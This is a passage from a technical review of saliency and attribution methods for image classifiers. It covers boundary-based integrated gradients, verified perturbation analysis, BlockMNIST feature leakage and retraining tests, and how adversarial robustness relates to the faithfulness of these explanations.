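A search can fail here as well. Suppose PGD starts at (0, 0) and may change each input by up to 1. It raises $x_1$ to 1 but never moves $x_2$, because the gradient for $x_2$ is zero along its whole path, so it ends at (1, 0) with a lead of 0.8. If PGD instead starts at a uniformly random point within the same limits, it succeeds whenever $x_2$ starts above 0.3, which happens 35% of the time. The chance that ten random starts all fail is about 1.3%.

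Restarts help less when the hidden region is smaller. If the neuron switched on only when ten inputs all exceeded 0.3, about one start in 36,000 would succeed.

Integrated gradients can detect $x_2$ only from a suitable baseline. They give $x_2$ a score of 2.1 from the baseline (0, 1) but 0 from (1, 0), because the path from (1, 0) never leaves the region where the neuron is off. Both sets of scores satisfy completeness.

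### Attributions taken at the boundary

In *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) argue that an explanation of a classification should describe the nearest decision boundary, and that robust networks have readable saliency maps because their gradients already do so. ("Normal" in the title refers to the normal vector, the direction perpendicular to a surface.)

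Their argument begins with a condition on how fast the gradient $g$ may change. A saliency map is $(\lambda,\delta)$-robust at $x$ if

$$\|g(x')-g(x)\| \le \lambda\,\|x'-x\| \quad\text{whenever } \|x'-x\|\le\delta .$$

Proposition 1 then states that if the closest boundary point $x'$ lies within $\delta$, and $n$ is the boundary's normal vector there, the saliency map differs from it by at most

$$\|n-g(x)\| \le \lambda\,\|x-x'\| .$$

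The proof takes one line, since Wang and colleagues compute $n$ as the gradient at $x'$ and substitute it into the condition. The proposition is true almost by definition, and its usefulness depends on whether $\lambda$ is small in real networks. In the two-input example, the gradient jumps by 3 at a distance of 0.3, so $\lambda$ must be at least 10. The bound is then 6.3, while the actual difference is 3.

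When there are several classes, the boundary between two of them lies where their scores are equal, so its normal $n$ is the gradient of the difference between the scores. Wang and colleagues use the gradient of the original class's score alone. If brightening a picture raised the scores for "dog" and "cat" equally, brightness would still contribute to their $n$, even though it has no effect on which of the two classes wins.

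They propose two attributions. The boundary-based saliency map is the gradient of the original class's score at the closest adversarial example instead of at the image. Boundary-based integrated gradients (BIG) use that adversarial example as the baseline, so they average the gradients of all the regions on the straight line between it and the image. In the example the methods give these scores, ignoring signs for the two gradients:

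| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 0.2 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 1) | 0 | 2.1 |
| Integrated gradients from (1, 0) | 0.2 | 0 |
| Boundary-based saliency map | 0.2 | 3 |
| BIG | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Both boundary methods identify $x_2$ as the input that matters, provided that someone has found the right boundary point.

To look for that point in real networks, Wang and colleagues ran several attacks and kept the closest adversarial example that any of them found. They started with PGD at a series of budgets, then added the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small perturbation that changes the answer, and an improved version of PGD. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, PGD alone found adversarial examples at an average $\ell_2$ distance of 0.41. Adding the Carlini–Wagner attack reduced this to 0.12, and the improved PGD did not reduce it further. Ordinary PGD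 raises the loss as far as the budget allows instead of stopping at the boundary, and the smallest budget in the series was 0.2.

The search succeeded on at least 98.7% of CIFAR-10 images, but on ImageNet only on 72% of images for the standard network and 74% for the one trained with an $\ell_2$ budget of 3. When every attack failed, the procedure used the last point PGD had reached, although the network's prediction had not changed there. More than a quarter of the ImageNet "boundary" attributions therefore come from points that may be far from a boundary.

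### Whether robust gradients match the boundary

Wang and colleagues compared ordinary attributions with their boundary versions on ResNet-50 networks, using 1,500 correctly classified ImageNet images. The table gives the average $\ell_2$ distance between the two:

| Comparison | Standard | $\ell_2$, 3.0 | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map and its boundary version | 8.48 | 0.41 | 2.25 | 1.61 |
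| Integrated gradients and BIG | 17.07 | 0.69 | 1.74 | 1.45 |

On CIFAR-10, the gap between the two saliency maps fell from about 60 for a standard network to 1.2 for a robust one. This suggests that robust networks' gradients align better with the decision boundary.

However, these are distances between the vectors as computed, and the paper does not mention rescaling them to the same length. When two vectors of equal length are 60° apart, the distance between them equals that length. If the gradient and the boundary's normal both had length 8.48 in the standard network and 0.41 in the robust one, and were 60° apart in each, the distances would match the table even though the alignment had not improved.

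Adversarial training shortens gradients, and we can roughly estimate how much from the distances to the boundary. The closest adversarial examples were on average 0.55 away for the standard ImageNet network and 2.6 away for the $\ell_2$-trained one. If the original answer's lead had to fall by the same amount in both, the average slope to the boundary was almost five times smaller in the robust network. Robust networks are also less confident, so the lead is probably smaller and the slope smaller still. The gap between saliency maps shrank about twentyfold. Shorter gradients may explain much of that reduction, and measuring the angle between the vectors would show how much is left to explain.

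The same problem affects a result about noise. Wang and colleagues show that for a one-layer network, averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does, brings it closer to the gradient at the boundary as the noise increases. (Their proof replaces the distance to the boundary with a certified lower bound, so the result holds only where the two are nearly equal.) In the two-input example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 pushes $x_2$ past 0.3 in about 16% of the copies, and the average gradient becomes (−0.2, −0.48), which reveals the hidden input. On a ResNet-50, the gap between the averaged gradient and the boundary gradient also shrank as they added more noise, but averaging gradients that point in different directions also gives a shorter gradient, which could itself reduce the gap.

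### Scores based on boxes around objects

Wang and colleagues also tested whether boundary attributions fall on the object in a photograph, using the boxes people drew around objects in ImageNet. In the table below, "Overlap" is the area shared by the box and the positively scored pixels, divided by the total area they cover. "Inside" is the share of all positive attribution that falls in the box. "Positive" is the share of the attribution in the box that counts towards the class. Each cell gives the result for the standard network, then for the network trained at an $\ell_2$ budget of 3.

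| Method | Overlap | Inside | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG | 0.38 / 0.39 | 0.54 / 0.74 | 0.87 / 0.92 |
| Boundary-based saliency map | 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.47 / 0.60 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| Adversarial gradient integration | 0.33 / 0.39 | 0.48 / 0.64 | 0.58 / 0.88 |
| Saliency map | 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.47 / 0.60 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| Gradient × input | 0.35 / 0.33 | 0.46 / 0.63 | 0.50 / 0.55 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.34 / 0.34 | 0.55 / 0.62 | 0.50 / 0.51 |
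| Integrated gradients | 0.34 / 0.33 | 0.50 / 0.65 | 0.51 / 0.65 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.34 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.64 | 0.53 / 0.77 |

BIG does best in almost every comparison, and it also led on a fourth measure, how tightly the attribution clusters. The standard network's saliency map does no better than a map of random positive and negative scores, which would get 0.33, 0.50 and 0.50 if the boxes covered half of each image.

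The row for the boundary-based saliency map is a problem for the theory. If standard networks have noisy saliency maps because their gradients miss the nearest boundary, taking the gradient at the boundary should help, but it changed nothing. Wang and colleagues respond that a single piece of the boundary is too little to capture the relevant features, so BIG combines several.

There may be a simpler reason for BIG's advantage. For a linear score with weights $w$, the closest boundary point is $x' = x - kw$ for some positive number $k$, so BIG gives each pixel the score

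$$(x_i - x'_i)\,w_i = k\,w_i^2 .$$

A squared weight is never negative, wherever the pixel lies, so a high "positive" score doesn't show that a method has found the object. Squaring also increases contrast. Weights of 1 and 3 become scores of 1 and 9, so the map looks sharper although it contains no new information. Real networks are not linear, but an attack still moves most pixels against the gradient, so the effect should partly carry over. Wang and colleagues suspect that the choice of baseline explains some of the gain in positivity and clustering. A saliency map with its values squared would be a useful control.

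Even a perfect score would mainly show that a map is recognisable, because a network may rely on the background. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some boxes miss relevant objects or are too large, but even exact boxes wouldn't show whether the network relies on the background. Planting a feature in the training data would test faithfulness better.

Wang and colleagues tested faithfulness directly on a photograph of a black dog and a white dog that a network had labelled "Labrador retriever". Integrated gradients with a black baseline gave credit to the white dog, while BIG gave most of it to the black one. Erasing the black dog changed the label to "English foxhound", and erasing the white dog left it unchanged, so BIG was right in this case. Integrated gradients could hardly have picked out a black dog using a black baseline. This test is better evidence of faithfulness than the table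 of box scores, but it covers only one photograph.

### Adversarial examples as baselines

Other methods also use an attack to avoid choosing a baseline by hand. *An Adversarial Approach for Explaining the Predictions of Deep Neural Networks* (Rahnama and Tseng, 2020) ranks input features by how an attack on the network behaves. *Explaining Deep Neural Network Models with Adversarial Gradient Integration* (Pan, Li and Zhu, 2021) sums gradients along the path that PGD takes, which usually bends many times, instead of along a straight line.

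A bent path can give equivalent inputs different amounts of credit. For example, suppose a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) raises $x_1$ first and then $x_2$. The output of $\min(x_1,x_2)$ rises only during the second half, so $x_2$ gets all the credit. The straight path gives both inputs equal credit, which is correct because swapping them doesn't change the output. A path that follows PGD also inherits PGD's failures. In the two-input example, the path runs straight from (0, 0) to (1, 0), so $x_2$ would again get no credit.

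Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue for such baselines in general in *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration*. An adversarial example is close to the original image but classified differently, so the features that separate the two must matter to the decision, whereas a black image is an arbitrary baseline. Their method uses attacks that aim to fool several networks at once. On ImageNet, across five networks, it scored on average 32.6% better than other leading methods and 7.6% better than its predecessor. These scores measure how the class score changes as pixels are added or removed in order of importance, so they share the weakness of other tests that remove pixels.

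Attacks that fool many networks may also be a poor choice for explaining one of them. They tend to pick out patterns that networks share, as averaging over 270 networks did, and may miss a pattern that only that network uses. In *ABE* (2025), a toolkit with 17 attribution methods, however, the same group criticises adversarial gradient integration because its paths follow the boundary of a single model. That criticism makes sense if the aim is to learn about the task, but not to explain one network faithfully.

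An adversarial baseline also reintroduces a form of the black-pixel problem. BIG gives a score of zero to any pixel that the search leaves unchanged, however much the network depends on it. The scores also apply only to the comparison between the original image and that one adversarial example.

### Boundaries that gradient searches miss

When an attack fails, there may be no adversarial example within the perturbation budget, or the search may have missed one. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) therefore distinguishes audits, which look for counterexamples, from verification, which can rule them out.

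Exact methods show that PGD misses some adversarial examples. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) describes a search that represents each ReLU with an on/off variable, so it can consider every combination. On handwritten-digit networks trained to be robust, this search found an adversarial example for every image where PGD found one, and for some where PGD failed.

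Yu and Gao found a much larger difference. Their search also gives every neuron an on/off variable, but lets it vary continuously and adds a penalty when it differs from the neuron's actual state. This allows the search to move towards a neighbouring region even when the local gradient doesn't lead there. On an ordinary network for handwritten digits, the two methods performed about equally well. On an adversarially trained network, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.2, PGD succeeded on 4.92% of images and their search on 27.93%, although they ran PGD until it converged. They compared their search only with PGD and the one-step attack, so a stronger set of attacks might have found many of the same examples.

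We should expect PGD to do worse on robust networks, because adversarial training lowers the loss on the points that PGD finds. The remaining adversarial examples may lie where a gradient search seldom goes. In *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) designed a search over ReLU on/off patterns specifically for images on which every existing attack fails.

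These failures matter for explanations as well as for security. Even the 100,000 restarts that Mądry and colleagues ran would probably not have found a region that only one start in a million reaches. When a search on a robust network ends at a recognisable dog, there could still be a closer boundary point that doesn't resemble any object.

### Checking every perturbation at once

Finding the exact nearest boundary point is NP-hard for ReLU networks, as Wang and colleagues note, so no known method solves every case in time that grows only moderately with network size. A network with 20 hidden neurons has up to about a million on/off patterns to consider, and each additional neuron can double that number. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) proves that slightly randomising the parameters doesn't remove this difficulty in the worst case, though this doesn't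 predict how long verification takes on trained networks.

A cheaper approach gives up the exact answer and computes limits that the output can't exceed. Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis*, built an attribution method, EVA, on such limits. For a set $\mathcal B$ of allowed perturbations, let $\underline f_c$ be a guaranteed lower limit on the score of the current class $c$ and $\overline f_{c'}$ an upper limit on that of a rival. The largest possible overlap is

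$$\overline{AO}(\mathcal B) = \max_{c'\neq c}\;\overline f_{c'}(\mathcal B) - \underline f_c(\mathcal B).$$

If this is negative, no adversarial example exists in $\mathcal B$. To score a group of pixels $u$, Fel and colleagues hold those pixels fixed, recompute the overlap for the smaller set $\mathcal B_u$, and take the difference:

$$\mathrm{EVA}(u) = \overline{AO}(\mathcal B) - \overline{AO}(\mathcal B_u).$$

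In the two-input example, with changes of up to 1, the lead can fall to −1.3, which is an overlap of 1.3. Holding $x_2$ at zero keeps the lead at 0.8 or more, an overlap of −0.8, so $x_2$ scores 1.3 − (−0.8) = 2.1. Holding $x_1$ fixed leaves an overlap of 1.1, so $x_1$ scores 1.3 − 1.1 = 0.2. The calculation has no starting point and always includes the region where the neuron switches on.

The limits become loose for large networks. The simplest technique carries a range of possible values from layer to layer without tracking how the values are related. If two neurons both output $x_1$, which lies between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the true result is always 0, but the ranges allow anything from −1 to 1. EVA subtracts one loose limit from another, so an attribution may be too high or too low even though each limit is guaranteed.

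Tighter limits improved the results. Fel and colleagues compared four ways of computing them on handwritten digits. The average overlap fell from 4.58 with the loosest limits to 1.55 with the tightest, and the correlation-based fidelity score rose from 0.22 to 0.43. A plain saliency map scored 0.38, so a guaranteed method with loose limits did worse than a single gradient. On CIFAR-10, EVA scored 0.35 and the best of the ten other methods scored 0.16. EVA was also several hundred times faster than a method that runs many attacks per image.

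For ImageNet, they had to give up the guarantee. They sampled perturbations to estimate the range of activations in a late layer and computed the limits only from that layer to the output. Perturbations that the sampling missed can produce activations outside the estimated range.

Proofs for individual pixels take far longer. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, go through an image pixel by pixel and use a verifier to check whether the network's answer can change if this pixel varies along with those already freed. If the verifier proves that the answer can't change, the pixel is an "invariant" and remains free to vary. If the verifier finds a changed answer, the pixel is a "counterfactual" and stays fixed. If time runs out, the pixel is "unknown" but also remains free.

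This took an average of 74 minutes per handwritten digit and 109 minutes per CIFAR-10 image on a network with 230,000 ReLUs, trained to make such proofs easier. Each average covers only three images. Of the 784 pixels in a digit, about 207 were counterfactuals and 249 were unknown. De Palma and colleagues show one digit whose counterfactual pixels suggest a readable change into another digit, but they judged this by eye.

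The statement about the invariants is faithful in a strong sense, because no combination of allowed changes to those pixels can alter the answer. But which pixels count as invariants depends partly on the order. For example, let $f = 1 - 0.6x_1 - 0.6x_2$ at (0, 0), with changes of up to 1. Changing either input alone leaves $f$ at 0.4 or higher, while changing both can lower it to −0.2, which alters the answer. The two inputs are interchangeable, yet whichever comes first is an invariant and the other is a counterfactual.

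This work is also further evidence that ordinary attacks miss adversarial examples. When De Palma and colleagues added a search concentrated on a small, promising part of the allowed set, the average number of counterfactual pixels per digit rose from 151 to 196. Most of the increase came from pixels that had been unknown. On CIFAR-10, the number barely changed.

### One route among many

Even a perfect search for the nearest boundary point returns only one way of changing the network's answer. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), a verification method for convolutional networks, found that the same handwritten 3 could become a 5 or an 8 within the same perturbation budget. One change explains why the network chose 3 over 5 and the other why it chose 3 over 8, but an untargeted search would return whichever it reached first. The nearly perpendicular perturbations of Mądry and colleagues suggest that there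 may be many more ways to reach even a single target class.

The norm also affects the result. In the two-input example, the nearest boundary point is (0.04, 0.63) in the $\ell_2$ norm and (0.59, 0.59) in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which counts only the largest change to any input. A picture of the $\ell_\infty$ perturbation would show both inputs changing equally, even though $x_1$ accounts for only 12% of the fall in the lead. In the $\ell_1$ norm, which sums the sizes of the changes, the smallest perturbation leaves $x_1$ alone and raises $x_2$ by 0.63. Restricting the search to natural-looking changes would further bias which perturbation it finds.

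The size of a pixel's change in an adversarial example is a poor measure of how much that pixel mattered, especially under $\ell_\infty$, where the search often changes every pixel by the maximum allowed. Undoing the change in one part of the image at a time and rerunning the network would show which parts the new answer depends on.

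## A test with a known answer

Wang and colleagues could check an explanation by erasing one dog at a time because their photograph happened to contain two, but most photographs can't be used this way. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) avoided this problem in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* by building BlockMNIST, a dataset in which only half of each image carries information about the class.

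### Digits next to an uninformative pattern

Each BlockMNIST image consists of two blocks of 28 × 28 pixels, one above the other in random order. The signal block holds a handwritten 0 or 1, and that digit is the class. The null block holds a square with two diagonals, whatever the class.

Shah and colleagues trained standard and $\ell_2$-robust versions of a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the ResNet-50, and of a simple fully connected network, in which each neuron receives every output of the previous layer. The training budget for the robust ResNet was 2, enough to change every pixel by about 13 levels out of 255. For the robust fully connected network it was 4, enough to change every pixel by about 26 levels. The networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blacking out the null block changed almost none of their predictions. A map of what those predictions depend on should therefore highlight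 only the digit.

The standard networks' gradients highlighted both blocks, while the robust networks' gradients highlighted only the digit. The same was true for 2 against 4, for 3 against 7 and for all ten digits. Shah and colleagues also measured the share of the highest-scoring pixels that fell in the null block. It was much larger for standard networks, so the finding doesn't depend on visual inspection alone.

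Shah and colleagues tried five other attribution methods, including integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, and all five also highlighted the null block in standard networks. In robust networks, only one of them did, and only on the ResNet.

### Feature leakage

Shah and colleagues suspected that a standard network's gradient for an image highlights the places where informative features appear in other images as well as in that one, which they call feature leakage. To test this, they built a second dataset in which the digit is always on top. The standard networks' gradients now highlighted only the digit. These networks scored about 55% when the digit was at the bottom, barely better than guessing, so they had learned very little about digits in that position that could leak into the gradients.

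They also proved that leakage can occur in a simplified task. In its simplest form, an input has ten numbers. One of the first five, chosen at random, equals the label, +1 or −1, and all the others are zero. The theorem is about networks with a single, infinitely wide hidden layer. Earlier work had shown that if gradient descent on such a network converges, it reaches a max-margin classifier, which makes the lowest score for a correct label as high as possible for weights of a given total size. Shah and colleagues found one such classifier. Apart from a constant factor, it is

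$$f(x) = \max(0,\,1+s) - \max(0,\,1-s), \qquad s = x_1+\dots+x_5 .$$

The score depends only on the sum of the first five inputs, so the gradient is the same for all five, whichever of them holds the label. The gradient is zero for the last five, which never hold the label. The full theorem allows blocks of several numbers and a little noise. It shows that a max-margin classifier with leakage exists, but not that training must find it. However, standard networks trained on this task did show the same pattern.

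Adding up the inputs is a poor strategy under attack. If an attacker can change each input by 0.35, the sum can fall from 1 to −0.75, and the answer flips. When Shah and colleagues trained a network against this attack, its gradient highlighted only the input that held the label. They conjecture that adversarial training leads to a classifier of the form

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5}\big[\max(0,\,3x_i-1) - \max(0,\,-3x_i-1)\big].$$

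Here an input has no effect unless it is more than a third away from zero. The same attack lowers the score from 2 to 0.75, so the answer doesn't change. The gradient is zero except at the input that contains the label.

They could not prove the conjecture, and its exact weights look wrong. They state it for budgets close to 0.5, but with a budget of 0.45 an attack would lower this classifier's score to −0.75. Raising the threshold from a third to a half would fix this without changing which input the gradient highlights.

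Even for this robust classifier, an adversarial perturbation can change inputs that the saliency map doesn't highlight. Suppose $x_1=1$ and the other inputs are zero. The saliency map highlights only $x_1$. But the shortest $\ell_2$ perturbation that makes the score negative lowers $x_1$ to just under 0.5 and some other input, such as $x_2$, to just under −0.5. In BlockMNIST, this would be like half erasing the digit and half drawing the other one in the null block. The two methods differ because the gradient shows where the evidence for the current answer is, while the perturbation is the smallest change that replaces that answer. Shah and colleagues tested only attributions, so we can't conclude from their result whether adversarial perturbations of robust networks would stay inside the signal block. Measuring how much of each perturbation falls in the null block would be a simple test.

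### Whether standard networks use the null block

The standard networks' gradients may not be wrong. Drawing part of a 1 in the null block might well raise the score for "1", and a gradient should reflect that. Shah and colleagues accept that the highlighted null block reflects such counterfactual changes. They object that people use saliency maps to find the parts of an image that matter to the network's current answer, and would conclude that the square with diagonals is one of them.

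Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, instead treat leakage as a fault in the network, which they think relies on the null block. The blacking-out test counts against this for the network's answers, but not for its scores. One of the five attribution methods, which covers part of the image and records how much the score changes, also highlighted the null block. The block must therefore have some effect on the score, though seldom by enough to change the answer.

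An earlier study by some of the same researchers gives reason to doubt that robust training removes leakage completely. In *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) repeated the BlockMNIST experiment with integrated gradients and measured leakage as the $\ell_2$ length of the attribution in the null block.

| Training | Leakage | Accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attack |
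|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.657 | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, one-step attack | 3.324 | 0.0% |
| Penalty on the gradient's length | 3.461 | 21.1% |
| Adversarial, PGD | 2.313 | 28.1% |

They conclude that robustness alone doesn't prevent leakage. The result for the network trained with a gradient penalty supports this, since that network was far more robust than the standard one but leaked almost as much. Even PGD training removed only 37% of the leakage, which seems to contradict the clean maps that Shah and colleagues found. But the measure doesn't account for how much attribution falls on the digit. Integrated gradients add up to the change in the network's output, so a network with smaller scores tends to have a lower leakage figure wherever its attributions fall. The share of attribution in the null block would be a better measure.

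*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) used no attributions. It added a letter "A" to handwritten digits as a distractor, put noise on either the digit or the letter, and measured how well each network coped. A standard ResNet-18 coped better with noise on the letter than with noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust one. This is direct evidence that the robust network depends relatively little on the distractor.

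All these experiments use planted patterns that are simple and lie in separate parts of the image. In a photograph, a dog's outline and the texture of its fur share pixels, and the grass behind it may help predict the class. A gradient that highlights the correct half of a BlockMNIST image may still not show which of several overlapping patterns a network uses in a photograph.

### Retraining on the highest and lowest pixels

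For natural images, Shah and colleagues used a test that doesn't require knowing the informative features in advance:

1. Train a network and rank the pixels of every image by the size of its gradient.
2. Make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the top $k$% of pixels in each image, and another that keeps only the bottom $k$%. Set all other pixels to zero.
3. Train a new network of the same design on each copy.
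4. Subtract the second network's test accuracy from the first's.

If large gradients mark informative pixels, the difference should be positive. Random rankings give a difference of zero on average. Retraining lets the network adapt to missing pixels, and when Shah and colleagues skipped retraining, the results varied between network designs.

They ran the test on four datasets. For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet-10, a version of ImageNet with ten broad classes, the difference was negative whenever they kept less than 40% of the pixels, meaning the pixels with the *smallest* gradients were more useful for predicting the class. Standard fully connected networks passed the test on house numbers but did no better than random rankings on Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.

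The difference was positive for robust networks and grew with the training budget. On images of house numbers, for a network trained at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 2/255, the top 5% of pixels gave accuracy about 40 points higher than the bottom 5%. With three other network designs and 20% of the pixels, the differences were roughly −5, 2 and 1 points for standard training and about 15 points for adversarial training at 6/255. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) had already tested the loss gradients of robust networks quantitatively, but Shah and colleagues found a much larger gap between robust and standard networks.

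Zeng, Kowsar and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Deep Networks Explanations with Robust Attribution Alignment*, reached a similar result by removing the highest-ranked pixels and retraining on the rest. The table gives the accuracy after they removed 80% of the pixels. Lower accuracy means the map ranked more of the informative pixels highly.

| Ranking | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
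| Random | 82.2% | 38.3% |
| Standard network, saliency map | 80.0% | 36.8% |
| Standard network, SmoothGrad | 69.9% | 32.7% |
| Robust network, SmoothGrad | 63.7% | 26.5% |

The fair comparison is between the last two rows, because both average over noisy copies. On CIFAR-10, most of the improvement over the plain saliency map came from this averaging, not from robust training.

Zeng and colleagues also concluded that a robust network's map explains a standard network more faithfully than the standard network's own map does. The test can't show this, because it doesn't use the original network once the maps exist. The result indicates only which pixels help a new network predict the label. Someone who traced the animal in every photograph by hand might score very well without looking at any network. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and assume that the new network learns the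 same features as the old one. They cite evidence that networks of the same design tend to learn similar features, but even if this is true on complete images, a network trained on a tenth of the pixels may have to learn different ones.

Another objection is that the new network may learn from *where* pixels are missing. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, trained a ResNet-18 only on the masks that show which CIFAR-10 pixels an attribution method had selected. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for complete images. If a mask traces the shape of a horse, the new network can use that shape to classify the image, even if every pixel on the horse is gone.

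This could inflate the scores of robust networks, whose maps people find easier to recognise. Shah and colleagues found the same results when they filled the gaps with random noise instead of zeros, but the problem remains because a network can easily distinguish noise from a photograph. Their results at $k=50$ are more reassuring. The pixels missing from one copy there are exactly those kept in the other, so both copies reveal the same shape. The difference was still positive for robust networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10, so the pixel values must account for at least some of it.

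Rong and colleagues fill each gap with a weighted average of the neighbouring pixels plus slight noise, which makes the mask much harder to detect. The choice of filling affects which attribution methods rank highest. When eight methods were ranked by removing the most important pixels first and again by removing the least important first, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.01 with a fixed filling value and 0.61 with the new filling. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) also warns that the shape of the removed pixels can leak information, and reports results on a version of Rong and colleagues' test. Nobody seems to have repeated Shah and colleagues' comparison of robust and standard networks with the new filling.

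### Adding the same function to every score

A saliency map usually shows the gradient of a single class score. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that this gradient can be almost anything without affecting the network's predictions. Take any function $g$ of the image and add it to every class score, so that $\tilde S_c(x) = S_c(x) + g(x)$. Then

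$$\tilde p_c = \frac{e^{S_c+g}}{\sum_k e^{S_k+g}} = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}} = p_c, \qquad\text{but}\qquad \nabla\tilde S_c = \nabla S_c + \nabla g .$$

The probabilities stay the same for every possible image, but the gradient changes by $\nabla g$. For example, let $v$ be a drawing of a teapot, as a list of pixel values, and choose $g(x) = v^\top x - S_{\text{dog}}(x)$. The new "dog" score is $v^\top x$, and its gradient is the teapot for every image.

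An attack on the loss is unaffected. Its gradient changes by $-\nabla g + \sum_k p_k \nabla g$, which is zero because the probabilities add up to 1, so PGD takes the same steps as before. An attack on the difference between two scores, $S_c - S_k$, is also unaffected because $g$ cancels, but an attack that raises only one score does change.

This is another reason to prefer the difference between two scores to the single score that Wang and colleagues used at the decision boundary. It doesn't explain feature leakage, though, because the simplified task has a single score whose sign gives the answer, and adding $g$ to it would change the predictions. Shah and colleagues also repeated the retraining test with loss gradients on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10, and standard networks still failed the test while robust ones passed.

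Tests that delete pixels can have the same weakness. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) describes one that avoids both retraining for each method and the clues in the mask's shape. This test compares each patch's attribution with how much deleting the patch lowers the class score. Adding $g$ to every score could change the size of this drop without changing any prediction. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy instead.

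Loss gradients are not completely reliable either. Srinivas and Fleuret add a tiny, rapid wave, $a\sin(mx)$, to the loss. With $a=0.001$ and $m=10{,}000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but its slope can change by 10. The wave could also send PGD in the wrong direction, since PGD follows the slope, but a 0.001 change in the loss would rarely affect whether a perturbation PGD finds changes the network's answer.

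Ordinary training has no obvious reason to produce a teapot, but deliberate training can produce something similar. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) trained networks whose gradients highlighted an arbitrary patch in the top left corner of every image. Accuracy was the same as with normal training, and SmoothGrad maps also became unreadable.

Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that gradients usually look meaningful because the scores also contain an unintended model of what images in each class look like. If $e^{S_c(x)}$ is proportional to how common image $x$ is within class $c$, the gradient of $S_c$ points towards more typical images of that class. Adding $g$ changes this model of images without changing the classifier.

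To test the idea, they trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, using penalties that made this hidden model better or worse. To generate each image, they started from a random input and changed it to raise the network's score for an intended class. They then used a separate classifier to check whether the image belonged to that class.

| Training | Accuracy on photographs | Generated images judged correct |
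|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Better model of images | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Worse model of images | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| Penalty on the gradient's length | 76.6% | 80.1% |

The network with the worse model of images had noisier gradients than the one with the better model, yet it classified photographs more accurately. A network evidently doesn't need readable gradients to classify well.

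The more readable gradients also did better in a test that, unlike Zeng and colleagues' retraining test, used the standard network itself. Srinivas and Fleuret replaced the pixels that each network's gradient ranked lowest and measured how much accuracy the standard network kept. It kept more when the pixels were ranked by the gradient of the network with the better model of images, or of the one with the gradient penalty, than when they were ranked by its own gradient. The standard network's own gradient is therefore a poor guide to which pixels it can do without. Srinivas and Fleuret conjecture that training a network to have a better model of images may have similar effects to adversarial training, since both often work by limiting the gradient, but they did not test this.

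## Why saliency maps of robust networks are sparse, and whether that makes them faithful

A standard network's saliency map usually gives some score to almost every pixel, while a robust network's map is often sparse, with a few large scores and the rest close to zero. Researchers have proposed several explanations, which differ on how much a sparse map reveals about the patterns a network uses. The simplest relies only on how the small changes in an attack add up.

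### A penalty on small weights

As in the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, the worst $\ell_\infty$ perturbation lowers a linear classifier's score by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. Take a classifier with one weight of 1 and a hundred weights of 0.05. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the attack lowers the score by

$$0.1\times 1 + 100\times 0.1\times 0.05 = 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 .$$

The small weights cause 0.5 of this loss, although each is a twentieth the size of the large one. Training against the attack therefore acts like an $\ell_1$ penalty, which adds the sum of absolute weights to the loss and tends to push many weights to zero. A linear classifier's gradient is its weights, so its saliency map becomes sparse too.

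An $\ell_2$ attack instead lowers the score by $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$, which is about 0.112 here. Removing all hundred small weights would reduce that only to 0.1, so training against $\ell_2$ attacks does little to remove them.

*Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (Chalasani, Chen and colleagues, 2018) showed that the threshold in that artificial task also applies to single training steps, for a broad class of loss functions. On average, a training step under $\ell_\infty$ attack shrinks a positive weight if its input's average agreement with the label is below $\varepsilon$. The proof assumes that inputs are independent within each class, but neighbouring pixels are correlated.

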